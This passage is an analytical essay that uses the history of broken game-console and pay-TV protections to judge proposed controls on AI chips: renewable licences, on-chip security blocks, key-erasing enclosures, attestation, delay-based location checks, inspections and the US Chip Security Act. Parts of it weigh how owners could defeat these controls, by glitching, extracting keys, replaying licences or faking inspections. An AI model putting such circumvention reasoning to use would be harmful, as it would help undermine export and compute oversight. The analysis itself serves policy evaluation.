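The number of protections a console had is a poor guide to how long they lasted. The slides by bushing and colleagues compare fourteen security features on four consoles. The Xbox had four, the Wii eight, and the Xbox 360 and PlayStation 3 nine each. Yet in Steil's list the Wii lasted one month and the Xbox four, and the PlayStation 3 lasted four times as long as the Xbox 360. Some features matter far more than others. The Wii encrypted and signed entire game discs, for example, but checked installed software only when it was installed.

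The Switch is a better test because Nintendo fixed the boot ROM early in the console's life and kept selling it for years. Old and new Switches ran the same games and appealed to the same buyers, so demand was much the same for both. Owners could break an old Switch over USB but generally had to fit a modchip to break a later one, so better engineering clearly raised m here.

The Xbox 360's hypervisor outlasted its disc drive's protection, which failed years before the reset glitch, but this is weaker evidence of good engineering than it seems. The drives were an obvious weakness. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Tech Focus*, Microsoft had used off-the-shelf models with unencrypted software. But once owners could play copied games by altering the drive, pirates had little reason to attack the hypervisor, so it probably faced less determined opponents.

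### Low demand for breaking the Xbox One

Even a weak protection can last if few hackers want to break it. The protection on Nintendo's GameCube of 2001 was much simpler than the Xbox 360's, but both lasted twelve months in Steil's list. He explains that hackers neglected the GameCube because the more powerful Xbox had come out at the same time.

Several commenters on Hacker News give the same explanation for why the Xbox One's protection lasted so long. Most of its games were also available on the PC, often in better quality, so people who wanted to copy, cheat at or preserve them could do so there. Microsoft's developer mode also gave hobbyists a legal way to run emulators, programs that play games made for older consoles. One commenter concludes that Microsoft's best protection was to make a console that nobody cared enough to hack. If they are right, v was low in the model.

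Another commenter disagrees, writing that the people who had broken the Xbox 360 very much wanted to break its successor too, but "they were just outgunned". Both commenters are anonymous and neither offers evidence. The claim about PC games also does not apply to Xbox One owners who had no PC capable of running them, since copied games would have been worth a good deal to them.

The attack that eventually broke the Xbox One is more informative. If the console had lasted only because few people were interested in breaking it, the first skilled person to try seriously should have got in fairly easily. Gaasedelen's double glitch was very difficult even for an expert, so the console was hard to break, at least by this route. There may be an easier route that nobody has looked for.

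Microsoft had also long since stopped making the console by the time Gaasedelen finished his work, so there was little money left in hacking it. Demand for copied games can't have been much of his motive. It would help to know how many people of similar skill tried earlier and failed, but hackers rarely publish failed attempts.

### Do hobbyists break consoles first?

Steil has argued since 2007 that hobbyists do the hard work of breaking a device's protection and pirates benefit from it. In the list he presented that year, the PlayStation 2 is the only device that hackers opened to run copied games. He says all the others broken by then were opened to run Linux or "homebrew", the hobbyists' word for their own software, and he treats piracy as a side effect. On this view, a maker who lets owners run their own programs removes the most capable attackers' reason to attack.

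Steil's main evidence is the PlayStation 3. It supported Linux at launch, and hackers showed little interest in breaking it for almost three years. Sony released the Slim without Linux in September 2009, Hotz published his attack on the hypervisor in January 2010, and Sony removed Linux from the older consoles in April. PSJailbreak followed in August and the signing keys in December. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* reported that fail0verflow said the removal motivated it. Steil even says that if Sony had kept Linux, the PlayStation 3 would have been the first console that nobody ever hacked, although he reminded the audience at fail0verflow's talk that correlation is not causation.

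Domke made what looks like a successful prediction. While PSJailbreak was still new, he wrote that it already gave pirates what they wanted, but that others would keep working to bring back Linux and would probably destroy the rest of the console's security in the process. Fail0verflow did much of this in December. But Domke knew people in these circles, so he may have heard what they were working on.

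Steil's list favours his conclusion because of what he counts as a hack. It omits the altered disc drives of the Xbox 360, which existed purely to play copied games. Domke admits that Steil ignored them and that they perhaps deserve their own row. Steil also writes that hackers broke the Wii within a month in order to run Linux, but according to bushing and colleagues, disc-drive chips that allowed copied games appeared first. Bushing first showed unapproved code running on the Wii in December 2007, a year after the launch. Steil may have had an earlier, more limited hack in mind. If we count from the first copied game, pirates came first on both consoles.

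Pirates occasionally helped the hobbyists. Domke's hypervisor attack was easiest to start from a disc in an altered drive, though he insists that swapping discs made it work in an unaltered one. A commenter who argues with him claims that an Xbox hack circulated among game copiers before somebody released it as a way to run Linux. The commenter also says he once developed a hack for piracy and added restrictions only to protect himself from lawsuits. Nobody has verified either story, but a stated interest in Linux doesn't prove a hacker's motive. Steil and fail0verflow also wanted makers to permit Linux, which gave them a reason to believe that forbidding it was dangerous.

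PSJailbreak is a difficult case for the hypothesis. Steil acknowledges that a company developed and sold it before hobbyists copied it. Some commenters doubt that anyone could have developed such a product in the four months after Sony removed Linux from the older consoles. If they are right, the work began earlier, perhaps in response to the Slim or just to make money.

A commenter on Hacker News suggests that Linux may also have protected the PlayStation 3 by drawing attackers to the wrong target. Because they could start from Linux, they spent years attacking the hypervisor that confined it, which was very hard to break. The USB flaw that PSJailbreak later used was much easier to exploit. The dates alone cannot show whether the protection lasted because attackers lacked a motive or because they were looking in the wrong place.

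Official support for Linux did not protect the PlayStation 2 from modchips. Sony sold Linux as a separate kit, which another commenter says cost about 500 euros and came out almost two years after the console. The hypothesis also does not fit pay-TV very well, and Domke allows that pay-TV may be an exception. Kuhn was a hobbyist, but his Season7 depended on an algorithm that somebody else had obtained, and two commercial pirates reconstructed the algorithm in BSkyB's series 10 cards.

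The Xbox One fits Steil's hypothesis, because it had a developer mode and its protection lasted a long time. It fits the other two explanations equally well, because it also had better protection than earlier consoles and fewer exclusive games. Comparing it with the PlayStation 4, released the same month, does little to show which explanation is right, because the two consoles differed in both their protection and their games.

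The Switch 2 may eventually provide a better test. Its predecessor attracted both pirates and hobbyists, so many people will probably want to break it. If it is still unbroken in ten years, low demand is unlikely to be the reason.

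## Would the hardware of a governed AI chip withstand its owner?

The stronger proposals for governed AI chips exist only as designs or early prototypes, so nobody has had a chance to break one. Pay-TV cards and game consoles can still help in judging them, because owners defeated some kinds of protection and bypassed others. But an AI company has far more money than a console owner and far more to gain from a break. On the other hand, a regulator can send inspectors to a data center, whereas console makers could not inspect their customers' homes.

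### What the chip would enforce or report

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes two functions for AI chips. The chip could let its owner prove facts to an outsider, such as how much computation went into training a model, without handing over the model or its data. It could also stop working without a valid operating licence, a signed permission that expires. A security module on every chip would check the licence and the chip's own software.

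A RAND Corporation working paper, also from January 2024, describes similar mechanisms. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty such mechanisms, one RAND scheme would cut a chip to 1% of its performance once its licence expired. Another would allow fast connections only among a fixed set of chips, so that an owner could not link thousands of them to train a very large model.

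*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more flexible version, which it calls flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, and all data to or from the chip would pass through that processor. The second processor could keep a running total of the computation used to produce a model and block any step that would take the total over an agreed limit. It could also require safety tests during training, or encrypt a finished model so that it runs only on approved chips.

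Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, checks the signature on its own software and can produce an attestation. But Nvidia designed these features for customers who share cloud computers, and the RAND paper, as Ansari quotes it, warns that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) gives the same warning with smuggled chips and dishonest data-center staff in mind. Other makers' chips have this weakness too. Such attestations rely on protected areas of a processor called trusted execution environments. According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), current ones are secure only if the people with physical access do not attack them. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that defeated attestation on current server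 processors.

### Three adversarial settings

How much protection a chip needs depends on who owns it. CNAS distinguishes three settings, as quoted in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and do not care whether they are discovered.

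A cloud company under domestic regulation would probably belong in the minimally adversarial setting. A smuggler, or a government that secretly breaks a treaty, would be covertly adversarial, and a government that has seized chips or left the treaty would be openly adversarial. Console hackers do not fit any of the three settings well. They published their breaks and gave talks about them, so they hardly feared discovery, but most had small budgets. The history of consoles therefore offers no clear example of an attacker with a large budget and little fear of discovery.

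### What an owner stands to gain

| | Game console | Governed AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Price | A few hundred dollars | Tens of thousands of dollars |
| Devices per owner | One or two | Up to 100,000 or more |
| Skill available to the owner | Mostly none, but a few owners are experts | Engineering staff, sometimes with chip designers |
| How a break spreads | Publication or sale to strangers | Within one company |
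| Heat and cabling | Moderate heat, few cables | Hundreds of watts per chip, dense high-speed cabling |
| Inspection | None | Possible, if law or treaty provides for it |

The cost model for consoles, N·(v − m) > F, also works here. F is still the cost of finding a break, and v − m is its value on one device minus the cost of applying it there. Suppose F is $1 million, as in the console example, but v − m is $20,000 instead of $100. The attack then pays for itself after

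1,000,000 / 20,000 = 50 chips, compared with 10,000 consoles.

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has published the cost of breaking a chip of this kind. The value of a break also depends on the rule the chip enforces. If a smuggled chip does not work without a licence, a break is worth nearly the full price of the chip. If the rule forbids only very large training runs, a company gains nothing from a break until it wants such a run, which could be worth billions.

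The 2024 CNAS working paper on the supply chain mentions a smuggler who obtained 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia. At $20,000 per chip, unlocking them all would justify spending up to $48 million on a break. O'Gara and colleagues note that leading developers typically train their systems on more than 100,000 chips, which at the same rate would justify spending $2 billion. Microsoft seems to have aimed to make breaking each Xbox One cost about $600. To have the same effect, a governed AI chip would need a per-chip cost, m, of tens of thousands of dollars.

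An AI company also has less need than a pirate to reveal a break. A pirate has to sell cards or modchips to strangers, so BSkyB and DirecTV could buy the products and study them. A company that unlocks its own chips doesn't have to sell the break to anyone, so the chip's maker may never learn of the flaw. Keeping the secret is still not easy, since engineers who know about it may report it or leave the company.

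The small number of owners also helps the regulator. Nintendo could not visit the owners of 15 million vulnerable Switches, but a chip maker knows most of its large customers and could replace faulty chips at a few hundred sites. According to O'Gara and colleagues, high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

A conventional security module is a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes to spread the lock over the whole chip. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would each control a piece of logic that the chip needs, such as a switch that routes data. Each block has a counter that starts at zero when the chip powers up. A valid licence raises the counter, and every operation lowers it. When the counter is at zero, the block stops the logic it controls.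 An owner without a licence would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic right next to them.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks this budget is tight once designers add protection against glitching and measurements of the chip's power consumption. But even blocks four times as large would take only 2% of the chip, so space is probably a smaller problem than the extra power and design work.

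The main type of block has a big advantage over a pay-TV card because it contains no secret. It checks licences with a public key, so an owner who reads out the whole block still cannot produce a licence. Pay-TV pirates could afford time on a focused ion beam machine because one opened card gave them the algorithm for all the others. An owner of Petrie's chips would have to use the machine to make thousands of edits to each one, at a scale too fine for most such machines. This would make m very high, even for an owner who knew exactly what to do.

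Glitching is harder to judge. Suppose a glitch against one block works one time in a hundred, as each of the two glitches on the Xbox One did. If ten blocks had to fail at the same moment, the chance would be one in 10^20, too low for a practical attack. But if the owner could defeat the blocks one after another and each stayed defeated, the attempts would add up instead of multiplying. Ten blocks would then take about 1,000 attempts and 10,000 blocks about a million, which is within the range of restarts that Gaasedelen's equipment carried out. Petrie's counters return to zero whenever the chip loses power, so an attacker who had to restart after every failed glitch would lose all progress. Petrie also suggests random timing and detectors that reset the counter when they detect a glitch. Whether the difficulty multiplies or adds up therefore depends on details that could be settled only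 by testing a real chip.

An owner might also avoid the blocks, as Xbox 360 owners avoided the hypervisor by altering the disc drive. Petrie describes the equivalent for an AI chip, which is to rearrange the calculation to use only circuits that no block controls. The remedy is to check that several blocks control every path in the layout. An owner might also be satisfied with a chip that only partly works, since chip makers already sell processors with some faulty units switched off.

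Every copy of a circuit has the same design flaws. If the logic that checks licences accepted a malformed one, as the Switch's boot ROM accepted too much data, that licence would open every block on every chip. Petrie therefore wants several types of block on each chip, some using a different signature method and some using no cryptography at all, so that no single flaw would open them all.

The party that issues the licences could also make a mistake. Petrie's example assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to about 3.7 trillion licences in five years. (Petrie's own total is ten times higher, which would fit 10,000 blocks per chip.) The proposed signature method is ECDSA, so if the issuer ever reused a secret number, as Sony did with the PlayStation 3, an owner who held both licences could calculate the private signing key. Because the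 matching public key is part of the silicon, the issuer could not replace it on chips already in use. Petrie suggests different keys for different batches of chips, and a signing procedure that requires several independent parties.

### Enclosures that erase their keys

Anderson and his students never found a way through the shell of the IBM 4758, the bank module that erases its keys when somebody cuts into it. The module is the best precedent for the enclosure that Petrie and colleagues have in mind. A fine mesh of conductors would surround the AI chip and its second processor. If someone broke the mesh, its electrical properties would change, and the electronics inside would erase the keys. A battery would keep the sensors working during transport and power cuts.

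Anderson and Kuhn pointed out that switching off the power may not be enough to erase a key. Some memory chips keep their contents for seconds without power, and for minutes or hours at very low temperatures. Petrie and colleagues therefore want sensors that measure temperature and detect sudden changes in it.

Erasing keys protects a bank module or a pay-TV card because the attacker wants the keys. The owner of an AI chip wants its computing power, which would remain after the keys were erased. An enclosure for AI chips must therefore also disable the chip, for example by blowing many tiny fuses all over it. Otherwise an owner could break the enclosure, throw away the second processor and use the chip without it. An owner who obtained bare chips before they were enclosed could also use them this way, unless each chip could work only with its own second processor.

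Destroying the chip when an attempt fails also makes practice expensive. An owner who ruins one chip for every one he opens pays for two chips to get one without restrictions. CNAS therefore argues that an enclosure can be a strong deterrent without being impossible to open. The deterrent weakens as an attacker improves. If only one attempt in ten fails, the ruined chips add about 11% to the cost of each unlocked one.

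The IBM 4758 handled bank PINs and produced little heat, whereas an H100 uses 700 watts. Petrie and colleagues calculate what would happen if the enclosure were a copper wall two centimetres thick, pressed against the chip and cooled from outside. The temperature difference across the wall is

(power × thickness) / (area × conductivity) = (700 × 0.02) / (0.00082 × 401),

or a little over 42 °C. With 20 °C outside, the chip would reach about 62 °C, which is acceptable. A chip of the same size that used twice the power would reach about 105 °C. Designers could instead put a liquid cooling circuit inside the enclosure and pass the heat to a second circuit at the wall. Every pipe and high-speed cable that goes through the wall is a place where the mesh has to leave a gap or make a detour.

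AI chips also fail often, and technicians cannot repair a chip if opening its enclosure destroys it. A larger enclosure around a whole server would be easier to design, but a single breach would remove the protection from every chip inside, and one failed part could disable them all.

False alarms may be the biggest obstacle. If each chip's enclosure raised only one false alarm in a hundred years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would still lose 1,000 chips a year, or nearly three a day. O'Gara and colleagues mention this problem without putting a number on it. The slow-clock detector on smart cards fell out of use because of false alarms. The operator of a data center would have a strong reason to ask the maker for less sensitive sensors. An enemy who learnt how to set off the alarms could destroy the whole cluster.

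A physical barrier would not stop the kind of attack that worked on the IBM 4758 bank module, which used a sequence of permitted commands. The processor that Petrie and colleagues propose would probably offer more commands than the IBM 4758 did, because it would have to measure computation, check tests, encrypt models and accept new rules. They want to publish the whole design so that outsiders can look for mistakes.

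Petrie and colleagues write that, judging by the public literature, the best enclosures are very difficult to get past. They do not know whether a state could do it, or what it would then cost per chip, so nobody knows m. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms could provide adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. The lower figure seems optimistic, because Microsoft took twelve years to get from the first Xbox to the Xbox One, and learnt from attacks on two consoles along the way.

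### Varied designs

O'Gara and colleagues suggest giving AI chips a variety of designs, for example by building important parts from circuits that the maker can configure differently on different chips. A break would then reach only some of them. With G equally common designs, the condition for a profitable attack becomes

(N/G)·(v − m) > F.

If an owner has 100,000 chips, v − m is $20,000 and F is $1 million, dividing the chips among ten designs does not help much, because each break would still open 10,000 chips and bring in $200 million. The maker would need more than 2,000 designs to make the attack unprofitable. If each break cost $100 million, more than 20 designs would be enough. Variety can therefore add to good protection but cannot replace it, and testing twenty designs leaves the maker less time for each.

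An owner may also attack the weakest design, as pirates could under SimulCrypt. An owner who needs 10,000 unlocked chips out of 100,000 would look for the easiest tenth. Putting several types of block on the same chip, as Petrie proposes, avoids this problem because the owner has to defeat all of them. The Xbox One's boot ROM checked two different signatures for the same reason.

O'Gara and colleagues also hope that the short life of AI chips will limit the damage. If owners replace their chips after about three years and each new generation corrects known flaws, attackers have to keep starting again. But many older systems, including DirecTV's HU card, the first Xbox, the Wii and the Switch, had cheap breaks within three years. A new generation may also inherit a flaw unknown to its designers, as the revised Xbox did. Still, an AI chip loses value as faster ones appear, so a break in its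 fourth year is worth less than one in its first.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The closest commercial precedent is a limit Nvidia put on its own graphics cards. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many cards that gamers could hardly find any. In February Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect the mining calculation and run it at about half speed. A spokesman said miners could not remove the limit just by changing the driver, the program a computer uses to control the card, because the driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another.

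The next month Nvidia itself released a test version of the driver that lifted the limit. The company withdrew it, explaining that it contained code meant for internal use, but people had already made copies. Because the copies were genuine Nvidia software, the cards accepted them. Nvidia began selling revised cards in May and extended the limit to other models.

In August 2021 a mining program reached about 70% of full speed on cards whose mining speed Nvidia had limited, apparently by running the calculation in a way the limiter only partly detected. In early 2022 hackers who had stolen data from Nvidia demanded that it remove the limit, and published certificates the company had used to sign software. That May the mining company NiceHash released a program that restored full speed on most of the limited models. Ethereum stopped using mining in September, so the limit no longer had a purpose.

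Miners thus needed about fifteen months to remove the limit on most cards, and they never had to open a chip. Once the programs existed, m was close to zero. A governed chip that had to recognise a forbidden training run would have the same problem as Nvidia's limiter, because the owner writes the program and can rearrange it until the chip no longer recognises it. A limit on total computation, or on the connections between chips, does not depend on recognising what the owner is doing.

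Nvidia had little reason to make the limit unbreakable. It earned money from every card a miner bought, no law required the limit, and a failure only annoyed gamers. A company that faced penalties for a similar failure would presumably test its drivers more carefully. Even so, it would have to keep every internal driver version and signing key from leaking for as long as the chips were in use.

### Preventing tampering and detecting it

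Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. The first is commercial actors, who mostly exploit weaknesses in software and licence checks, which current methods can address. The second is well-funded non-government groups, which can also glitch chips and measure their power consumption. For both tiers, Ansari recommends that breaking the chip cost more than obeying the rule. The third is states, which can edit and reverse-engineer chips in their own laboratories. For states, Ansari asks only that an attack leave evidence.

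Given the console record, the first tier looks too mild. Students and hobbyists have glitched consoles and recorded their internal connections at very little cost, and a company with thousands of AI chips could easily hire such people. Ansari may still be right about what companies will do, rather than what they can do, because a large company has much to lose if somebody finds an altered chip.

Ansari considers it implausible that even a state would edit thousands of chips one by one. This holds for Petrie's blocks, where each chip needs its own edits, but not if one opened chip reveals a secret or a flaw that works on all the others, as Huang's recording did on the first Xbox. Ansari worries more about a state that inserts a hidden weakness while the chips are still in design or production. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the countermeasures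 against such weaknesses and finds that no single one is sufficient.

The makers of nuclear weapons have dealt with such attackers for decades. Anderson and Kuhn report that American engineers relied on a code lock by itself only when they could bury it deep inside a large, complex weapon. They kept simpler weapons in containers with sensors. Both kinds had mechanisms to make a stolen weapon useless, and the first priority was always to destroy the code. After chip fragments a millimetre across survived the self-destruction of one control device in tests, programmers split each key into two parts and stored them more than a millimetre apart. Petrie's blocks resemble the buried lock and the enclosures resemble the containers, but soldiers also guarded the weapons.

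Anderson and Kuhn's advice to use explosives and guards applies when a designer must keep a key safe from a state. A designer who only needs a chance of detecting tampering can leave the device alone with its owner, as with the treaty's seismic sensors, if the construction is massive and inspectors can arrive without warning. An AI chip can't be protected by concrete as those sensors were, and in most countries it can't have foreign guards, but it can be inspected. CNAS accordingly recommends first making chips tamper-evident, so that an attack leaves marks an inspector can see.

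Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If an owner has altered a share f of the chips and inspectors examine n of them at random, the chance that they find at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If the owner has altered 10,000 chips out of 100,000, f is 10%, and examining 29 chips gives a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If the owner has altered only 50, the number that would repay the attack in the earlier example, inspectors would need to examine about 6,000 for the same chance. But 50 chips are of little use for training a frontier model, and Petrie's aim is to prevent the unauthorised use of more than 10,000. The calculation assumes that the marks are reliable and that the inspectors choose the chips. The smuggler with the 2,400 chips installed them in a Malaysian data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China, so a single visit, announced in advance,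 would provide little assurance.

Detection also has to come with a penalty. With the same illustrative figures, the owner spends $1 million to unlock 10,000 chips and gains $200 million. If the chance of detection is 95%, a penalty above about $210 million makes the attack unprofitable. Losing future chip supplies would cost a large AI company far more. Inspections must also be frequent enough to catch the owner before it finishes a forbidden training run, which may take only a few months.

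None of this would deter an openly adversarial government, which does not mind discovery and can turn the inspectors away. Petrie's main example of an attacker is a secret project with a budget of $1 billion, and a state could spend more. Spending $1 billion to unlock 10,000 chips comes to $100,000 per chip, several times the price of a chip. That would make sense only for a government that could not otherwise buy or make enough chips.

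## Could updates, licences and remote checks enforce limits on AI chips?

Pay-TV operators and console makers learnt not to rely on a device resisting its owner forever. They replaced broken protections, looked for altered devices and refused them service. A regulator could try all of this with AI chips. An operating licence that had to be renewed every month, for example, would combine much of it, because the issuer could refuse to renew it. The measures that Nvidia and the US Congress were adopting in December 2026 are more modest, because they are meant to show where a chip is, not to stop it working.

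### From a random number to a licence

CNAS compares an operating licence to the product key that unlocks commercial software, except that the chip's maker or a regulator has to renew it regularly. One way to do this securely would be:

1. A security module on the chip generates a fresh random number and remembers it.
2. The owner sends this number and the chip's identity to the issuer.
3. The issuer looks up the chip in its records and decides whether to renew.
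4. If it agrees, it signs a message that contains the chip's identity, the random number and the length of the new licence.
5. The module checks the signature with a public key built into the chip, and checks that the identity and the number are its own. It then erases the number.
6. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another one.

The chip's identity prevents an owner from using one licence on a thousand chips. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. VideoCrypt's decoders were vulnerable to this kind of reuse because they accepted replayed answers. An owner who could make the chip repeat a random number, for example by glitching the circuit that generates it, could reuse a recorded licence.

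The chip also has to detect when the licence has run out. A clock inside the chip needs a battery, and an owner could supply a false date to a chip that takes the date from outside. CNAS describes a version called offline licensing, in which the chip uses up its licence as it performs operations. A licence for 30 days of work at full speed would last 60 days at half speed, but the owner would get the same amount of computation.

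This exchange does not show where the chip is. The messages can travel over any internet connection or on a memory stick, so a smuggler in China can keep renewing licences until the issuer learns that the chips have moved.

### How long a diverted chip keeps working

Suppose a chip renews its licence each time the old one expires, and the issuer refuses further renewals as soon as it learns that someone has diverted the chip. The current licence will then have half its term left on average, and at most its full term.

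| When the issuer discovers the diversion | 30-day licence: chip works for | 365-day licence: chip works for |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 15 days on average, 30 at most | About 183 days on average, 365 at most |
| After 90 days | 105 days on average, 120 at most | About 273 days on average, 455 at most |
| Never | No limit | No limit |

A careful smuggler would move the chips just after a renewal, so that they would keep working for at least one full licence period. That could be long enough to finish a large training run with a 365-day licence, but usually not with a 30-day licence if the issuer noticed quickly. A shorter licence would not, however, shorten the 90 days before discovery.

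### Updates that an owner cannot refuse

A PlayStation 4 owner could keep old software with a useful bug by giving up new games and online play. An AI company would give up much less by refusing an update, because its existing programs would still run. In CNAS's proposal, the security module would block a chip whose software is out of date. The licence could contain the lowest permitted version number, and the module would not start anything older.

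If every licence lasts 30 days, a correction would reach all working chips within 30 days of the issuer requiring it for renewal. With 365-day licences, some owners could keep a known bug for up to a year. The module would also need to record each update in a way the owner cannot undo, as the Switch does with fuses. Otherwise, the owner could reinstall the old version after renewing.

An update cannot fix a mistake in the silicon, such as the one in the Switch's boot ROM. A similar mistake in an AI chip's start-up code or licence-checking circuit would let an owner bypass both the licence and the required update. The maker would have to replace the chips, although it could sometimes block access to a flaw that attackers can reach only through software.

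CNAS suggests makers could start sooner by using an update to add an early form of licence to exported chips. Chips already on the market were not designed to resist their owners, so CNAS presents this as an additional precaution for exports to places where diversion is likely. Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining shows how quickly owners can remove such a restriction.

Updates can also change the rules after the sale, as when PlayStation 3 owners lost Linux. *Can hardware save us from software*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the sealed enclosures described in the previous section, would by design let authorised parties make such changes. A regulator could then correct a first rule that turned out to be wrong, but a buyer would not know which rules his chips would enforce three years later.

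### Attestation and duplicate identities

Nvidia already offers remote checks of its data-center chips through Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service it made generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a program on each server. The program collects measurements of the chip's software and configuration, which the chip signs with its own key. Nvidia's server compares these measurements with the expected values and reports a pass or a fail. The service repeats the check daily or whenever the customer requests it.

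The owner could alter the agent, because its code is public and it runs on a computer he controls. But he could not forge the chip's signature without the chip's key. Other data the agent collects, such as temperatures or error counts, may have less protection if the chip does not sign it. Attestation also works only on Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, not on Hopper chips such as the H100.

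The obvious way to avoid attestation is to keep a chip from reporting. If a regulator required every chip to report, a missing report would be suspicious, but chips also stop reporting when they are broken, switched off or in storage. Suppose 1% of 100,000 chips are silent for these reasons on any day. The regulator would then have 1,000 chips to ask about, and another 50 that had been smuggled would be hard to pick out at first.

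An owner who extracts a chip's secret key can run a program that imitates the chip in an approved data center while the chip itself works elsewhere without reporting. A server can detect a copied identity only if two devices present it, as Nintendo could when two Switches presented the same cartridge certificate. Here only the program would contact the server, so it would find no duplicate. If the chip needed licences, the program could request them and pass them to the chip.

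### Registries and inspections

CNAS wrote in its 2024 working paper that neither exporters nor the US Department of Commerce had a reliable way to know who held AI chips after export. A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and approved location, and owners would have to report every sale. By itself, the registry would contain only what owners chose to report. A buyer can set up a shell company in days for a few thousand dollars, according to CNAS, and investigators may need years to expose it.

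Investigators can use sales records to learn where a server came from, but only after somebody has found it. Bloomberg reported in 2026 that it had found servers with Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, then confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, an article on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET.

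Inspectors can count chips before they disappear, but they may end up counting replicas. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes a US indictment alleging that a group used replica servers to fool inspections. An intermediary in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and the group allegedly diverted some $510 million worth to China within a few weeks in 2025. No court has yet established these claims.

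An inspector could expose a replica by having each chip sign a random number on the spot. The signature shows that somebody has the chip's key, and a physical examination shows whether the chip is there. The two checks are more useful together, and inspectors also have to arrive without much warning. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, makes a practical objection to the bill that Congress was considering in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The bill refers only to "periodic" audits, and an owner who knows the date of an audit can move the evidence.

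### Measuring distance by the delay of a signal

A regulator can also check a chip's location without visiting. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second (a millisecond), the distance d to the chip is at most

d = 300 × t / 2 kilometres,

where t is the delay in milliseconds. The division by two is there because the signal travels both ways. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China.

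An owner can delay a reply but cannot send it before he knows the random number. He can therefore make a chip seem farther away but not closer, and making it seem farther away would only harm him. CNAS favours this method because it reveals neither the chip's exact location nor what the chip is doing.

The calculation gives only a maximum distance, so delays can make a chip in a permitted place appear to be possibly outside it. Signals in optical fibre travel only about 200 kilometres per millisecond and rarely take the direct route, and the chip needs time to reply. These delays matter little in Singapore, which is far from China. But Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a server in the same city in under a millisecond. Computing a signature can take longer than that, but this time would not count if the chip were designed to send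 a quick reply first and the signature afterwards.

A location check locates whatever device holds the chip's secret key. If the owner has extracted the key, a cheap computer in Malaysia can respond in place of a chip in Shanghai. The check is therefore no more reliable than the physical protection of the key.

Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing anything, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this remote access, but enforcing it requires checking a cloud company's customers as well as its chips.

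### What can a maker withhold from an isolated cluster?

When Nintendo bans a console, the owner loses online play and downloads, so the console is worth less. A ban might not reduce the value of an AI cluster, because its chips need electricity, data and a connection to one another, but nothing from Nvidia's servers. Some owners would even prefer to keep their clusters offline to protect their models from theft.

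A maker can still withhold some things the owner will want later, most obviously new drivers and other software. But old versions would keep working, and an owner could get new ones from another customer, much as miners kept copies of the driver that Nvidia released by mistake. The maker could prevent this by requiring a licence for the chip itself, but then it would be relying on the chip's hardware again.

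Withholding repairs is a slow way to enforce limits. If 5% of an owner's chips fail each year and he gets no replacements, about 86% (0.95³) still work after three years. Even at a 10% failure rate, about 73% would. By then he may want newer chips anyway.

The maker's best option is to refuse to sell more chips to an owner who won't accept the limits. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring companies in Southeast Asia to join Fleet Intelligence before they could become official cloud partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains that they might agree because partners get preferred access to Nvidia's chips. The threat of losing access works well on companies that expect to keep buying, but it has little effect on a shell company set up for one purchase or a government that already has all the chips it needs.

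A maker can also stop supplying a whole region, whereas Nintendo tried to ban particular consoles. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. If it did, honest buyers had to wait along with any smugglers.

Renting chips would avoid much of this. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in an article for CNAS that the United States should rent AI chips to China rather than sell them. The chips would then stay with the cloud company, which could refuse a customer before a job starts, as a streaming company can refuse to send a film. Customers would have no physical access to the chips and so could not open them. This would remove the central difficulty of protecting pay-TV cards and consoles, provided that the cloud company itself follows the rules and knows who its customers are.

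### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to stop AI chips from being smuggled to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that on 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not done so when Eastland wrote.

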